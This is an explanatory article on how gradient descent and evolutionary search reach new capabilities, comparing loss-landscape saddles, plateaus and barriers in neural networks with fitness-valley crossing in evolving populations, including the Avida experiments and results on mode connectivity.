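# How neural networks acquire new capabilities through incremental search

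## What is being searched, and what counts as a step?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Its behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), the adjustable numbers by which it multiplies the signals passing through it. Large language models can have trillions of weights, according to *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of the theory of such models (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026).

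Engineers decide how a network's weights connect and set them to small random numbers. A training procedure then changes the weights little by little, searching among all their possible settings. Almost none of these settings does anything useful, but a few give the network a capability, meaning reliable success on a defined kind of task, such as adding three-digit numbers. The question is how small steps can lead from a random setting to one of those few.

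### The loss and the gradient step

Training needs a number to lower. That number is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For N training examples it is the average of the losses on the single examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θ is the list of all the weights, xᵢ is an input, and yᵢ is the output the network should give for that input. The loss landscape is the surface we get by plotting the loss as a height over every possible setting of the weights, so lower points are better.

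Gradient descent walks downhill on this landscape. The gradient ∇L(θ) is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased. In *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, a review of search methods, García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2025) give the update in its standard form:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

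The step size η is a small positive number that the engineer chooses.

A model with two weights is enough to show one step. Its output is w₁ × w₂ × x, and its single training example has input 1 and correct output 1. With squared error, the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², and its slopes with respect to w₁ and w₂ are 2(w₁w₂ − 1)w₂ and 2(w₁w₂ − 1)w₁. If the weights start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, the output is 0.5, the loss is 0.25, and the slopes are −1 and −0.5. With η = 0.1, the weights move to 0.6 and 1.05, the output rises to 0.63, and the loss falls to about 0.137. Training a large model repeats this step many thousands of times with more weights.

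The slope is accurate only near the current weights. With η = 2, the same slopes would move the weights to 2.5 and 2, where the output is 5 and the loss is 16. In practice, computing the gradient over a whole dataset takes too much computation, so engineers estimate it at each step from a small random sample of examples, called a mini-batch. A single step can then raise the overall loss slightly even while the trend is down. So gradient descent uses the local slope to predict which change will help and makes that change, rather than trying a change and keeping it only if it works.

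### Where the search gets its signal

Gradient descent gets its signal from the slope, and it dominates because the slope takes little compute to calculate. An algorithm called backpropagation runs the network forwards on an example, then works backwards from the error with the chain rule of calculus, and obtains the slope for every weight in one backward pass. Measuring the same slopes by nudging the weights one at a time would take at least one run of the network per weight. Gradient descent does, however, need a score that has a slope to follow. The number of correct answers on an exam doesn't have one, because it stays constant under tiny changes to the weights and then jumps. Researchers therefore train the network to lower a smooth loss and hope that the exam score improves as well.

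Evolutionary search compares mutated copies of networks. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate networks, scores each one, picks the better ones as parents, and makes new candidates by mixing and randomly altering them. In the two-weight model, a mutant of (0.5, 1) at (0.6, 1) has a loss of 0.16 and a mutant at (0.4, 1) has a loss of 0.36, so selection favours the first without any calculus. The method works with any score a computer can evaluate, but each evaluation gives only one number, however many weights have changed. Evolution strategies, a related method, add random noise to one set of weights, score each noisy copy, and move the weights towards the noise that scored well, which amounts to a rough estimate of the gradient.

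In reinforcement learning, the network makes an attempt, such as a move in a game or a worked answer to a problem, and a rule or a judge gives it a reward. Training then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable. This usually uses gradient descent, but the gradient is calculated from the probabilities that the network gave to its choices, so the scoring rule can be as abrupt as "right" or "wrong". If every attempt fails, the rewards are all the same and don't indicate which change would help.

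### Minima, saddle points, plateaus and barriers

Suppose the loss depends on a single weight, with L(w) = 3w⁴ − 16w³ + 18w² + 27. The loss is 27 at w = 0, rises to 32 at w = 1 and falls to 0 at w = 3. The point w = 0 is a local minimum, meaning that its loss is lower than at any nearby point, but it is not the lowest overall. Gradient descent that starts at w = 0.5 and takes small steps will settle there. A barrier, which is a region of worse performance between the present state and a better one, separates w = 0 from w = 3. To cross it, the loss has to rise by 5 before it can fall by 32.

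At a saddle point, all the slopes are zero, as at a minimum, but some direction still leads to lower loss. The two-weight model has a saddle point at (0, 0), where the loss is 1. Moving both weights to 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.56, while moving them to 0.5 and −0.5 raises it to 1.56. Gradient descent started at exactly (0.5, −0.5) moves to the origin and stops there. If the weights differed even slightly in magnitude, it would move on to lower loss. The randomness of mini-batches creates such differences, which is one reason García Fernández and colleagues give for the method's success.

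With many weights, saddle points should far outnumber local minima. *Connections between physics, mathematics and deep learning* (2018) gives a simple argument for this. At a point of zero slope, the landscape can curve up or down along each of D directions, and the point is a minimum only if all D curve upwards. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, the chance of a minimum would be 2 to the power of −D, which for just 100 weights is less than one in 10³⁰. Curvatures in a real network don't behave this way, so the argument is a heuristic and the number can't be trusted. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) reviews more careful work that supports the same conclusion. On random error surfaces, points of zero slope at high error are typically saddle points, and local minima tend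 to lie close to the lowest achievable error. The paper adds that the flat ground around a saddle point can slow a search so much that the saddle point looks like a local minimum.

That flat ground is the usual picture of a plateau, a stretch of search in which performance hardly changes. If the two-weight model starts at (0.01, 0.01), again with η = 0.1, its loss is 0.9998 at first, 0.992 after ten steps, 0.75 after twenty and 0.007 after thirty. The weights grow by about a fifth at every step from the beginning, but the loss hardly changes during the first ten steps because their product is still too small. Starting with weights ten times smaller delays the drop in loss by only about thirteen steps.

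The same pattern holds for larger networks of this linear type. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) derives a wait near each saddle point that grows with the logarithm of one over the size of the starting weights, followed by a quick move to the next saddle point. The wait is longer in deeper networks. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) study networks with a common nonlinearity in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, and their bound implies that with three layers, starting weights ten times smaller make the wait roughly ten times longer. However, a plateau alone doesn't establish that there is a saddle point. For transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) notes that saddle-point explanations rest on strong assumptions, including starting weights that shrink towards zero.

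*BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual measure of the barrier between two trained networks with about the same loss: the highest loss on the straight line between their weights, minus the average loss of the two ends. In the two-weight model, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both solve the task perfectly. The line between them runs through the origin, so the barrier is 1. Every other path between them also reaches a loss of 1, because w₁ must pass through zero, where the loss is always 1. The straight line between the solutions (0.5, 2) and (2, 0.5) has a barrier of about 0.32 at its midpoint, but a curved path on which w₁w₂ stays equal to 1 joins them at zero loss throughout. A barrier on the straight line therefore does not mean that every path has one, and gradient descent need not follow a straight line.

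A "valley" is undesirable in biology but desirable in machine learning. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the landscape picture in 1932 with fitness as the height, so populations climb towards peaks, and a valley is a region of low fitness that they must cross. In machine learning the height is loss, so a valley is a region of low loss. García Fernández and colleagues use the word this way when they describe gradient descent zig-zagging through narrow valleys, as does the title of *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019), which goes on to mention "equal-loss valleys". The word "barrier" is unambiguous in both fields.

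### Worse by which measure?

During a search, the training loss can rise, the score on one task can fall, or a mechanism inside the network can decay. Each can happen without the others, so anyone who says that a search "got worse" has to specify which one they mean.

The loss is an average, so it can improve while one of its parts gets worse. Gan and colleagues describe a formula that predicts a language model's total loss as a weighted sum of its losses on separate domains, such as web text or code. If the loss falls by 0.10 on a domain that makes up nine tenths of the data and rises by 0.30 on the remaining tenth, the total still falls by 0.06.

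The clearest experimental case is in-context learning, the use of examples in the input to solve a task without changing the weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters followed by one unlabelled image. Each character kept the same label throughout training, and the unlabelled character always had matches among the eight, so the network could succeed either by looking back at the examples or by memorising the labels in its weights. To distinguish the two, the researchers tested it on sequences with freshly shuffled labels, where only looking back helps. Accuracy on that test rose and then fell as training continued, while the training loss kept decreasing. An earlier study with identical settings missed the decline because it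 stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. The data were artificial and the models small, but *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) reproduced the fading in another setup and gives a possible explanation, which is that the solution that best fits the training data may work poorly on new data and take gradient descent a long time to find.

Part of the mechanism behind a capability can remain after the network's score falls. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined the inside of a two-layer transformer during the same kind of decline. In-context learning there depended on attention heads, components that move information between positions in a sequence, in both layers. As the capability faded, the first-layer heads changed their role, while the second-layer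 heads changed little and became part of the strategy that replaced it. When the team put the second layer from the end of training into earlier states of the network, in-context learning still rose and then fell across those states.

Language models show more ordinary declines. *Forget About It* (2025) reports that when models with 3 and 11 billion weights were trained on one task after another, the loss on the first task rose as the loss on each new task fell. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), longer initial training on general text made models better before further training for particular uses but worse after it. Neither decline seems inevitable. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that mixing in data like the original training text, which the model can generate itself, greatly reduces forgetting if the network is large enough, although most of its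 experiments used models of at most 46 million weights. The update rule would lead us to expect this, because if an old task contributes nothing to the current loss, no slope opposes its decline.

### The puzzle, and three routes

A complex capability needs many parts that work together. Evolutionary search keeps a small change only if it helps now, and gradient descent adjusts weights only in directions that immediately reduce the loss. Why would either produce the first part, if it is useful only once the others exist?

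The difficulty already appears in the two-weight model. At (0, 0), changing either w₁ or w₂ alone achieves nothing because the other weight is still zero, so the task requires changing both.

A search might reach such a capability in three ways. It might improve performance steadily because each part brings some gain before the others are in place, as in the run from (0.5, 1). It might cross a plateau, where the parts grow or drift with almost no visible effect until they begin to work together, as in the run from (0.01, 0.01). Or it might have to cross a barrier, where performance gets worse before it improves, as from w = 0 to w = 3 on the one-weight curve. Gradient descent with small, exact steps cannot cross a barrier. It would need noise, larger steps or a change in the loss itself, and an evolving population would need some of its members to survive while performing worse.

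Whether the search appears to be making progress also depends on what one measures. The training loss of the transformers that lost their in-context learning was falling steadily at the time.

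## When must an evolving population get worse before it gets better?

In Sewall Wright's fitness landscape, each location is a genotype, or one complete set of genes, and its height is the genotype's fitness, the rate at which its carriers reproduce. A mutation is a step to a neighbouring location. A population that climbs may end up on a low peak with a higher one nearby.

A population may have to get worse before it gets better even when the better genotype is only two mutations away. Suppose the present genotype has fitness 1, either mutation alone lowers it to 0.99, and the two together raise it to 1.1. Both routes to the better genotype then pass through a worse one. Barton and Zuidema (2003) point out in *Evolution* that RNA molecules face a similar barrier. They fold by pairing up their bases, so changing one base breaks a pair, and changing its partner to match restores it.

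A population occupies many locations at once, however, which gives it two ways to cross a fitness valley. In a small population, luck in who reproduces (genetic drift) can spread a harmful mutation to every member. The whole population then becomes less fit and stays that way until the second mutation appears. In a large population, a descendant of a few carriers may acquire the second mutation before their lineage dies out. Biologists call this stochastic tunnelling, and *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) stresses that most of the population never has the lower fitness.

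Wright wanted to combine the advantages of large and small populations. According to *Sewall Wright* (Crow, 1994), his "shifting balance" theory holds that evolution does best in a large population split into many partly isolated groups. Trial and error can proceed separately in each group, and a combination that succeeds in one can spread to the rest. The geneticist R. A. Fisher disagreed, and according to the genetics site Genes to Genomes, their quarrel lasted all their lives and continued in the field after Wright died in 1988.

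### Waiting times for the three routes

*The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) calculates how long each route takes. In an asexual population, every individual has one parent, so both mutations must arise in the same line of descent. N is the number of individuals, μ is the chance per generation that an individual acquires the next mutation needed, s is the advantage of the final genotype, and δ is the disadvantage of the intermediate one. The worked example uses N = 100,000, μ = one in a million, s = 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

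If the first mutation already brings the advantage s, the route is uphill. A new mutant appears on average once every ten generations (Nμ = 0.1). Most mutant lineages die out by chance, and each survives with probability roughly s, or one in ten. The expected wait is therefore about 100 generations.

On a plateau the first mutation neither helps nor harms. A neutral lineage has a chance of about 1/T of lasting T generations, and one that does grows to about T members. Over those generations, its members provide about T² opportunities for the second mutation. Each opportunity yields a surviving double mutant with probability μs, which is one in ten million. T² must therefore be about ten million, so T is about 3,200. Roughly one first mutant in 3,200 founds a lineage that lasts this long, and a first mutant appears every ten generations, so the wait is about 32,000 generations.

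At a barrier, selection keeps the lineage from growing much beyond 1/δ = 100 members. About one lineage in 100 reaches that size, and one that does has about 10,000 opportunities to succeed, which give it a one-in-a-thousand chance. So only one first mutant in 100,000 succeeds, and the wait is a million generations.

| Route | First mutation alone | Expected wait | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
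| Uphill | helps | 1/(Nμs) | 100 generations |
| Plateau | has no effect | 1/(Nμ√(μs)) | about 32,000 generations |
| Barrier | harms | δ/(Nμ²s) | 1,000,000 generations |

The constants depend on details of the model. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2015) uses a different model of reproduction, in which a helpful mutant survives with probability 2s, and this halves all three waits. The table also assumes the mutations must come in one fixed order. If either can come first, the plateau and barrier waits halve again. Neither change affects the ranking. Weissman and colleagues checked their theory against simulations, with 500 runs per setting, and found close agreement except where Nμ is near 1, where the error reached about 30 percent.

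The formulas also imply that crossing a shallow barrier takes as long as crossing a plateau. If δ is well below 2√(μs), which is about 0.0006 here, the lineage gets its second mutation before selection has had time to act.

Requiring an extra mutation lengthens the wait far more across a barrier than across a plateau. Suppose the advantage requires three mutations instead of two. If both intermediates are neutral, the wait grows by a factor of about 18, to roughly 560,000 generations, although a population of 100,000 is barely large enough for that formula to hold. If both intermediates reduce fitness by 0.01, the wait grows by a factor of δ/μ = 10,000, to ten billion generations. A large population can therefore drift across a fairly wide plateau, but it can cross a deep barrier only if the crossing requires few mutations.

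In the example, mid-sized populations take the longest to cross the barrier. With the other numbers unchanged, crossing takes about 1.8 million generations with 100 individuals, 100 million with 1,000, 10 million with 10,000 and one million with 100,000. Below about 700 individuals, the whole population drifts across the barrier instead of tunnelling. A population of 1,000 is too large for the harmful mutation to take over by luck and too small to produce many double mutants. In a related result, Ochs and Desai found that mid-sized populations were the most likely to take an immediate gain that leads nowhere instead of crossing a barrier to a higher peak.

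Sexual reproduction complicates the calculation because recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes, can bring the two mutations together from different individuals but can also separate them again (Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, 2010, *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*).

### Evolving a complex function in Avida

These formulas start from a landscape that somebody has already specified. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) studied which routes a population takes towards something with dozens of parts. They used Avida, a software platform in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Each program, or digital organism, has a genome made of instructions from a set of 26. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 handled copying and 35 did nothing. Every population began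 with 3,600 identical ancestors and ran for about 16,000 ancestral generations.

An organism could run faster, and so reproduce sooner, by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The hardest function, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever two input strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The instruction set has only one logic operation, nand, and EQU needs at least five uses of it, plus instructions that move the intermediate results around. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions. Rewards rose with difficulty. The two easiest functions doubled an organism's energy supply, and EQU multiplied it by 32. No single mutation of the ancestor could produce even the easiest function.

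With all nine functions rewarded, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When the team rewarded only EQU, none of another 50 did, even though those populations tried nearly twice as many genotypes on average. Chance cannot plausibly explain this difference, but it may still have been possible to evolve EQU without the other rewards, since a true success rate of up to about 6 percent could also produce zero successes in 50 populations.

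No particular simpler function was essential. The researchers tested 36 more reward schemes, with ten populations each, in which they withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions. EQU evolved at least once under every scheme and in 124 of the 360 populations. In the 23 original populations that evolved EQU, the parent of the first EQU organism could perform four to eight of the eight simpler functions, but each of the eight was missing from at least one parent.

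The team traced one successful population and found why the simpler functions helped. The first organism to perform EQU appeared after 111 steps, where a step means an offspring that differed genetically from its parent. It had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed EQU. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler functions, so most of the machinery was already in place and being rewarded before a single mutation produced EQU.

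One might object that the researchers made this happen by rewarding the intermediate stages. Lenski and colleagues answer that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates, and that their experiment confirms this. That is a fair answer as far as the theory goes, but the researchers chose functions that build on one another, so the result doesn't show how often such a series is available to natural selection. Barton and Zuidema make the same point about population genetics in general, which can predict how a population will move once the landscape is known but does not determine what the landscape is.

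### Were the harmful steps needed?

Of the 111 steps that led to EQU in the traced population, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 lowered it. Fifteen of the 18 harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3 percent, but two reduced it by more than half. One damaged the organism's ability to copy itself, and the next mutation repaired the damage. The other, at step 110, destroyed the simple function NAND, and step 111 produced EQU. To test whether this loss had been necessary, the researchers reversed the mutation from step 110 in the first organism that could perform EQU, and the organism could no longer perform it.

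Only two organisms ever had the genotype at step 110, so this was a case of tunnelling. One family line crossed a deep barrier while the population as a whole stayed where it was.

The researchers repeated the test in all 23 successful populations. In five of them, the step immediately before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, reversing it eliminated EQU. They tested only that step, so they would have missed a dependence on earlier harmful mutations. But the test shows only that the finished genome needed the mutation, not that the population had no other way to reach EQU. Eighteen of the 23 populations reached EQU without a harmful step immediately before it.

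Barton and Zuidema find the harmful steps less surprising than they may seem. They expect drift to establish some harmful mutations in a population of only 3,600, and in asexual organisms a harmful mutation can also spread by "hitch-hiking" on a helpful one in the same genome. But drift can explain only the mildest cases. By the formula in Weissman and colleagues' paper, a mutation that lowers fitness by even 1 percent has practically no chance of taking over a well-mixed population of that size by drift alone. The more harmful steps must have hitch-hiked or been followed by a later mutation that more than made up for the harm.

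A second mutation can also rescue a harmful one more easily in Avida than in most living things. Barton and Zuidema estimate that harmful-then-helpful pairs accumulate at a rate of about μ₁μ₂ divided by the fitness lost to the first mutation, compared with μ₁ for single helpful mutations. The second mutation's rate, μ₂, therefore matters a great deal. In Avida, a given replacement of one instruction by another occurs about once in 10,000 copies, a hundred times the rate in the worked example above. Barton and Zuidema consider harmful-then-helpful pairs unlikely in most real organisms. They suggest that the pairs turned up so often in Avida because a population that has used up its single helpful steps may have to wait for the rarer double ones.

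A decade later, in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) ran Avida populations in which the software replaced every harmful mutation with a neutral or helpful one. Ordinary populations, where harmful mutations could still occur, reached much higher fitness in the long run.

The team then traced the ancestry of the most successful genotype in each ordinary population and undid the harmful mutations one at a time. In his account of the work, Covert reports that across 50 populations, each evolved for 45,000 generations, only 36 harmful mutations had combined with a later one to give a net benefit. Only 11 of those were necessary for the population's further progress, or about one for every four or five populations. Without these steps, he writes, evolution stalls, possibly for a very long time.

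According to the summary archived with the study's data, *Data from: Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations* (2013), raising or lowering the mutation rate substantially reduced or removed the benefit, while allowing sexual recombination did not. When the researchers banned neutral mutations instead, pairs of harmful and compensating mutations partly made up for the loss. Crossing barriers and drifting across plateaus can evidently substitute for each other to some extent.

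### Rugged landscapes with many directions

A genome can change in thousands of directions, rather than the two horizontal directions in a drawing of a landscape. The ancestor in Avida had 50 positions, each of which could change to any of 25 other instructions, so it had 1,250 neighbours one replacement away. Barton and Zuidema note that with so many directions, at least one is more likely to lead uphill.

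Suppose, as an extreme case, that each genotype's fitness is a random number unrelated to its neighbours' fitness. A genotype with 1,250 neighbours is a peak only if it is fitter than all of them, which has a 1 in 1,251 chance. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ genomes of length 50, so the landscape has more than 10⁶⁷ peaks, but almost every genotype still has at least one fitter neighbour.

Getting to one particular peak is harder. The 2019 paper on accessibility percolation studies random landscapes in which fitness lies between 0 and 1 and the target has the highest fitness. If the target is L mutations away, there are L! orders in which to make the mutations, where L! means L × (L−1) × ... × 1. For a starting fitness of u, a given order climbs all the way only if its L−1 intermediate genotypes all lie above u and happen to come in rising order, which has probability (1−u)^(L−1)/(L−1)!. Multiplying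 by the number of orders gives the average number of uphill routes:

L(1−u)^(L−1)

When the best genotype is ten mutations away, a population starting at the lowest fitness has ten uphill routes on average, while one starting at fitness 0.5 has about 0.02. A population that starts low usually has ways up, but one at moderate fitness will rarely find a direct climb to the best genotype. It may instead find a longer route, a nearer peak, or a route with a barrier in it. For routes with tunnelling, the paper adds the condition that the step out of the barrier must gain more fitness than the previous step lost, because the rest of the population still has the old fitness.

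Real landscapes are more orderly, and they contain many level stretches. Nelson and Grishin (2019), in *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?*, simulated the evolution of very short proteins whose fitness depended on how reliably they folded. In a population of 1,000, about 47 percent of mutations to already evolved sequences were strongly harmful, 28 percent were nearly neutral and 0.7 percent were helpful, so neutral mutations were about forty times as common as helpful ones. But deep barriers often separated the local peaks reached by climbing from random sequences, so level stretches do not connect all the peaks.

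### How often real genes cross barriers

Biologists still disagree about how much barrier crossing matters in nature. Weissman and colleagues argue that it could be routine in large populations, even where uphill steps are available, if the intermediates are nearly neutral. Their argument therefore applies best to plateaus and shallow barriers, while Barton and Zuidema's doubts apply best to deep ones. Weissman and colleagues concede that very little is known about which landscapes are typical.

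Some cases are fairly well established. *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism* (Van Egeren, Madsen and Michor, 2018) cites cancers in which a cell that has lost one of its two copies of a tumour suppressor gene grows less well than its neighbours, antibiotic resistance in bacteria, and the escape of influenza and HIV from the immune system. These populations are often large or mutate quickly, and both conditions favour tunnelling. In the paper's simulations, populations also crossed fitness valleys faster when genetically identical cells differed in growth rate and passed the difference on for several divisions, because a harmful mutation sometimes arose in an unusually fast-growing cell.

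In *From Bad to Good*, Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006) simulated evolving RNA molecules and found that mutations that were harmful when they arose accumulated almost as fast as helpful ones, without hindering adaptation. This was partly because many of them became helpful as they spread, once other mutations had changed the rest of the molecule.

The best estimates for animal genes come from mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy and carry their own small genome. Nelson and Grishin report earlier work by Meer and colleagues on transfer RNAs, small molecules used in building proteins. In mammalian mitochondria, paired bases in these molecules appear to have switched by crossing fitness valleys at least ten times deeper than whole-population drift would allow. If the effective population size is 2,500, as Nelson and Grishin assume for humans, the deepest of these valleys would lower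 fitness by about 1 percent, as in the worked example.

Nelson and Grishin's simulated proteins, with mutation rates set to match human mitochondria, gave broadly similar results. Over about six million years, a gene had roughly a 3 percent chance of crossing a barrier that lowered fitness by about 0.6 percent. Extrapolating to genes twice as long raised the chance to about 10 percent. The simulated proteins had at most 16 amino acids, whereas real ones usually have hundreds, and longer proteins might behave differently. The deepest crossings also changed the proteins little. In most of them, a harmful mutation replaced one amino acid, and a second mutation at the same site then replaced it with one similar to the original.

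## Do large neural networks have barriers that gradient descent cannot get round?

Gradient descent usually changes a single network, so unlike an evolving population, it can't send a few members across a barrier. If that network had a barrier on every side, training with small, exact steps would stop there. But large networks seldom seem to stop at a high loss, and there are several partial explanations.

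### From one multiplication algorithm to another

Digital circuits give a reason to expect barriers. A simple multiplying circuit works much as people do on paper. To multiply 23 by 14, it computes the four products 2 × 1, 2 × 4, 3 × 1 and 3 × 4, shifts them into place and adds them in a cascade. Karatsuba's method needs only three products. It computes 2 × 1 = 2, 3 × 4 = 12 and (2 + 3) × (1 + 4) = 25, subtracts the first two from the third to get 11, and adds 200 + 110 + 12 to get 322.

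Suppose an engineer converts the first circuit into the second by changing one part at a time. If the circuit forms the 25 before it can subtract anything from it, it gives the wrong answer, 200 + 250 + 12 = 462. How could small changes take a network from the first method to the second without passing through a state like this?

One reply is that a large network has room for both methods. Suppose separate groups of units compute the two answers, A and B, and the network outputs the mixture (1 − a)A + aB. Raising the single weight a from 0 to 1 switches from one method to the other. Squared error and most other common losses are convex in the output, which means that the loss of a mixture is never more than the same mixture of the two losses. Averaged over all the examples, this gives

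L(a) ≤ (1 − a)L(0) + aL(1)

For example, if the correct answer is 322, method A gives 320 and method B gives 323, their squared errors are 4 and 1. An equal mixture gives 321.5, with a squared error of 0.25, below the average of 2.5. If B has a lower loss than A, the loss stays below its starting value as the mixture shifts from A to B.

The mathematics is right, but it assumes that the network already has the second method, B, and leaves out how the network built it. While a is 0, B has no effect on the output, so the slopes for all the weights inside B are zero. The two-weight model has the same difficulty at (0, 0). If the two methods shared weights, building B could also damage A.

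Gradient descent may also fail to switch the network from one method to the other. If both methods always multiply correctly, the loss and its slope are zero for every value of a. If they instead answer 320 and 323, gradient descent on a would stop at two thirds, where the mixture is exactly 322, and the network would keep using both. Something besides the errors, such as a penalty on large weights, would have to favour one method.

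### Many directions, but not independent ones

Another reply is the counting argument for saddle points: with millions of weights, some direction should nearly always lead down.

A working memory chip has millions of connections, but rewiring any one of them makes it worse. Adding a row of memory cells and removing a column might improve it, but that takes many changes at once. Having millions of connections to change doesn't help, because they depend on one another. Even if a neural network's weights start out independent, they don't stay that way, because training adjusts them to fit one another.

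*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* reviewed results in 2014 on random error surfaces that rely on an assumption weaker than full independence. On these surfaces, whose heights follow a Gaussian distribution, the share of directions that curve downwards at a point of zero slope rises with the error. Local minima far above the lowest error become exponentially rarer as the number of dimensions grows. The memory chip example is consistent with these results, since a working design is presumably already close to the lowest error.

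A network's loss depends on its architecture and data, however, so it is not a random surface. To test the theory, the researchers located points of zero slope in a small network trained on shrunken images. As predicted, the share of downward directions rose with the error, but the curvatures didn't quite follow the predicted distribution. Because the test used only one small network, it is weak evidence for a claim about large ones.

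A network at a local minimum could also have an average loss very close to the best achievable and still lack a skill. Suppose only one training example in 10,000 needs that skill, and a network without it has an extra loss of 5 on that example. Learning the skill would lower the average loss by 0.0005.

*Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (Wu, Şimşek and Ged, 2025) gives an exact test of whether gradient descent has stalled at a local minimum in a network with one hidden layer and a single output. Each hidden neuron applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the inputs and multiplies the result by an output weight. A point where gradient descent stalls is a local minimum exactly when it has no "escape neuron". An escape neuron is unused because its output weight is zero, but a change in its incoming weights would make its response match part of the remaining error.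 Lowering the loss requires both that change and a change in the output weight, as at the saddle point of the two-weight model.

### Spurious valleys

A stronger result also relies on spare neurons. It concerns overparameterization, which means giving a network more weights than it needs to fit its training data. *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) defines the kind of trap that would matter most, called a spurious valley. For any loss level c, the settings of the weights whose loss is at most c may form several separate regions. A region is a spurious valley if it doesn't contain a global minimum, which is a setting with the lowest possible loss.

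On the one-weight curve from earlier, L(w) = 3w⁴ − 16w³ + 18w² + 27, the settings permitted at c = 30 form one stretch around w = 0 and another around w = 3. Only the second contains the global minimum, so the first is a spurious valley. If a landscape has no spurious valleys, every starting point has a continuous path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises.

Venturi and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer has no spurious valleys if the layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples. The result holds for any continuous nonlinearity and any convex loss. When the incoming weights are fixed, the output is a weighted sum of the neurons' responses, so the loss is convex in the output weights and has no bad minima. Adjusting the output weights alone can therefore reach the lowest possible loss, provided the responses are varied enough to combine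 into the best possible answers.

If the neurons' responses aren't varied enough, at least one neuron must be redundant, meaning that the others can together reproduce its response. One can shift its output weight onto the others without changing what the network computes. Its incoming weights can then change without affecting the output until it responds in a new way. After enough repetitions, the responses are varied enough, and the loss decreases along the rest of the path.

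The network must be very wide, with a million hidden neurons for a million training examples. A network that large can also memorise its training data. Venturi and colleagues warn that results of this kind bypass properties of the landscape that may matter more for performance on new data.

They also prove that no fixed width rules out barriers for all data when a network uses ReLU, a nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero, or one of several other common nonlinearities. For any width and any number M, however large, there is a distribution of data for which a search that starts in the wrong region will end at least M above the best loss. From some starting points in that region, every way out requires the loss to rise by at least M. The region has a positive volume, so a random start can land in it. This is consistent with the first theorem because such data always contain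 more distinct inputs than the network has hidden neurons.

Worst-case data may be rare, so Venturi and colleagues also study more general data with random starting weights. For ReLU-like networks with one output, there is, with high probability, a path from the starting weights to a loss close to the best possible, along which the loss never rises. If the function to be learned is smooth enough, the remaining gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the network's width. Spurious valleys can still exist, but mostly at low loss, much as on the random surfaces.

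A network with no spurious valleys can have barriers between good solutions. Venturi and colleagues show that linear networks of any width and depth have no spurious valleys under squared error. The two-weight model is one of these networks, and it has a barrier of 1 between its solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both solutions are global minima, so a search that reaches either one doesn't need to cross the barrier.

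### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Two groups looked for such connections in practical image classifiers in 2018. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights. Test error rose sharply along the straight line between two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. It reached 90 percent, no better than guessing, for an architecture called VGG-16, and 80 and 66 percent for two residual networks, which have connections that skip over layers.

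The team then connected the two trained networks by a path with a single bend, keeping the ends fixed and training the position of the bend. At each step they picked a random point on the path, computed the slope of the loss there and moved the bend to lower the loss. Loss and test error were nearly constant along the resulting paths. Researchers call this mode connectivity, where a mode is one of the trained solutions. Networks along a path also made different predictions, so they were not all the same function expressed in different weights.

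Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, adapted a method from chemistry. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two trained ones, then adjusted each intermediate network to lower its loss. They allowed only movement at right angles to the chain, so that the networks could not slide along it to either end. The table gives some of their averages over pairs of networks. CIFAR-100 has a hundred categories, compared with ten in CIFAR-10, and DenseNets are another architecture whose connections skip layers.

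| Network | Images | Training loss at the ends | Highest training loss on the path | Test error at the ends | Highest test error on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer, 12 channels | CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| Three convolutional layers, 48 channels | CIFAR-10 | 0.092 | 0.116 | 13.4% | 15.2% |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 5.6% | 6.0% |
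| Residual network, 8 layers | CIFAR-100 | 1.089 | 1.155 | 39.6% | 40.6% |
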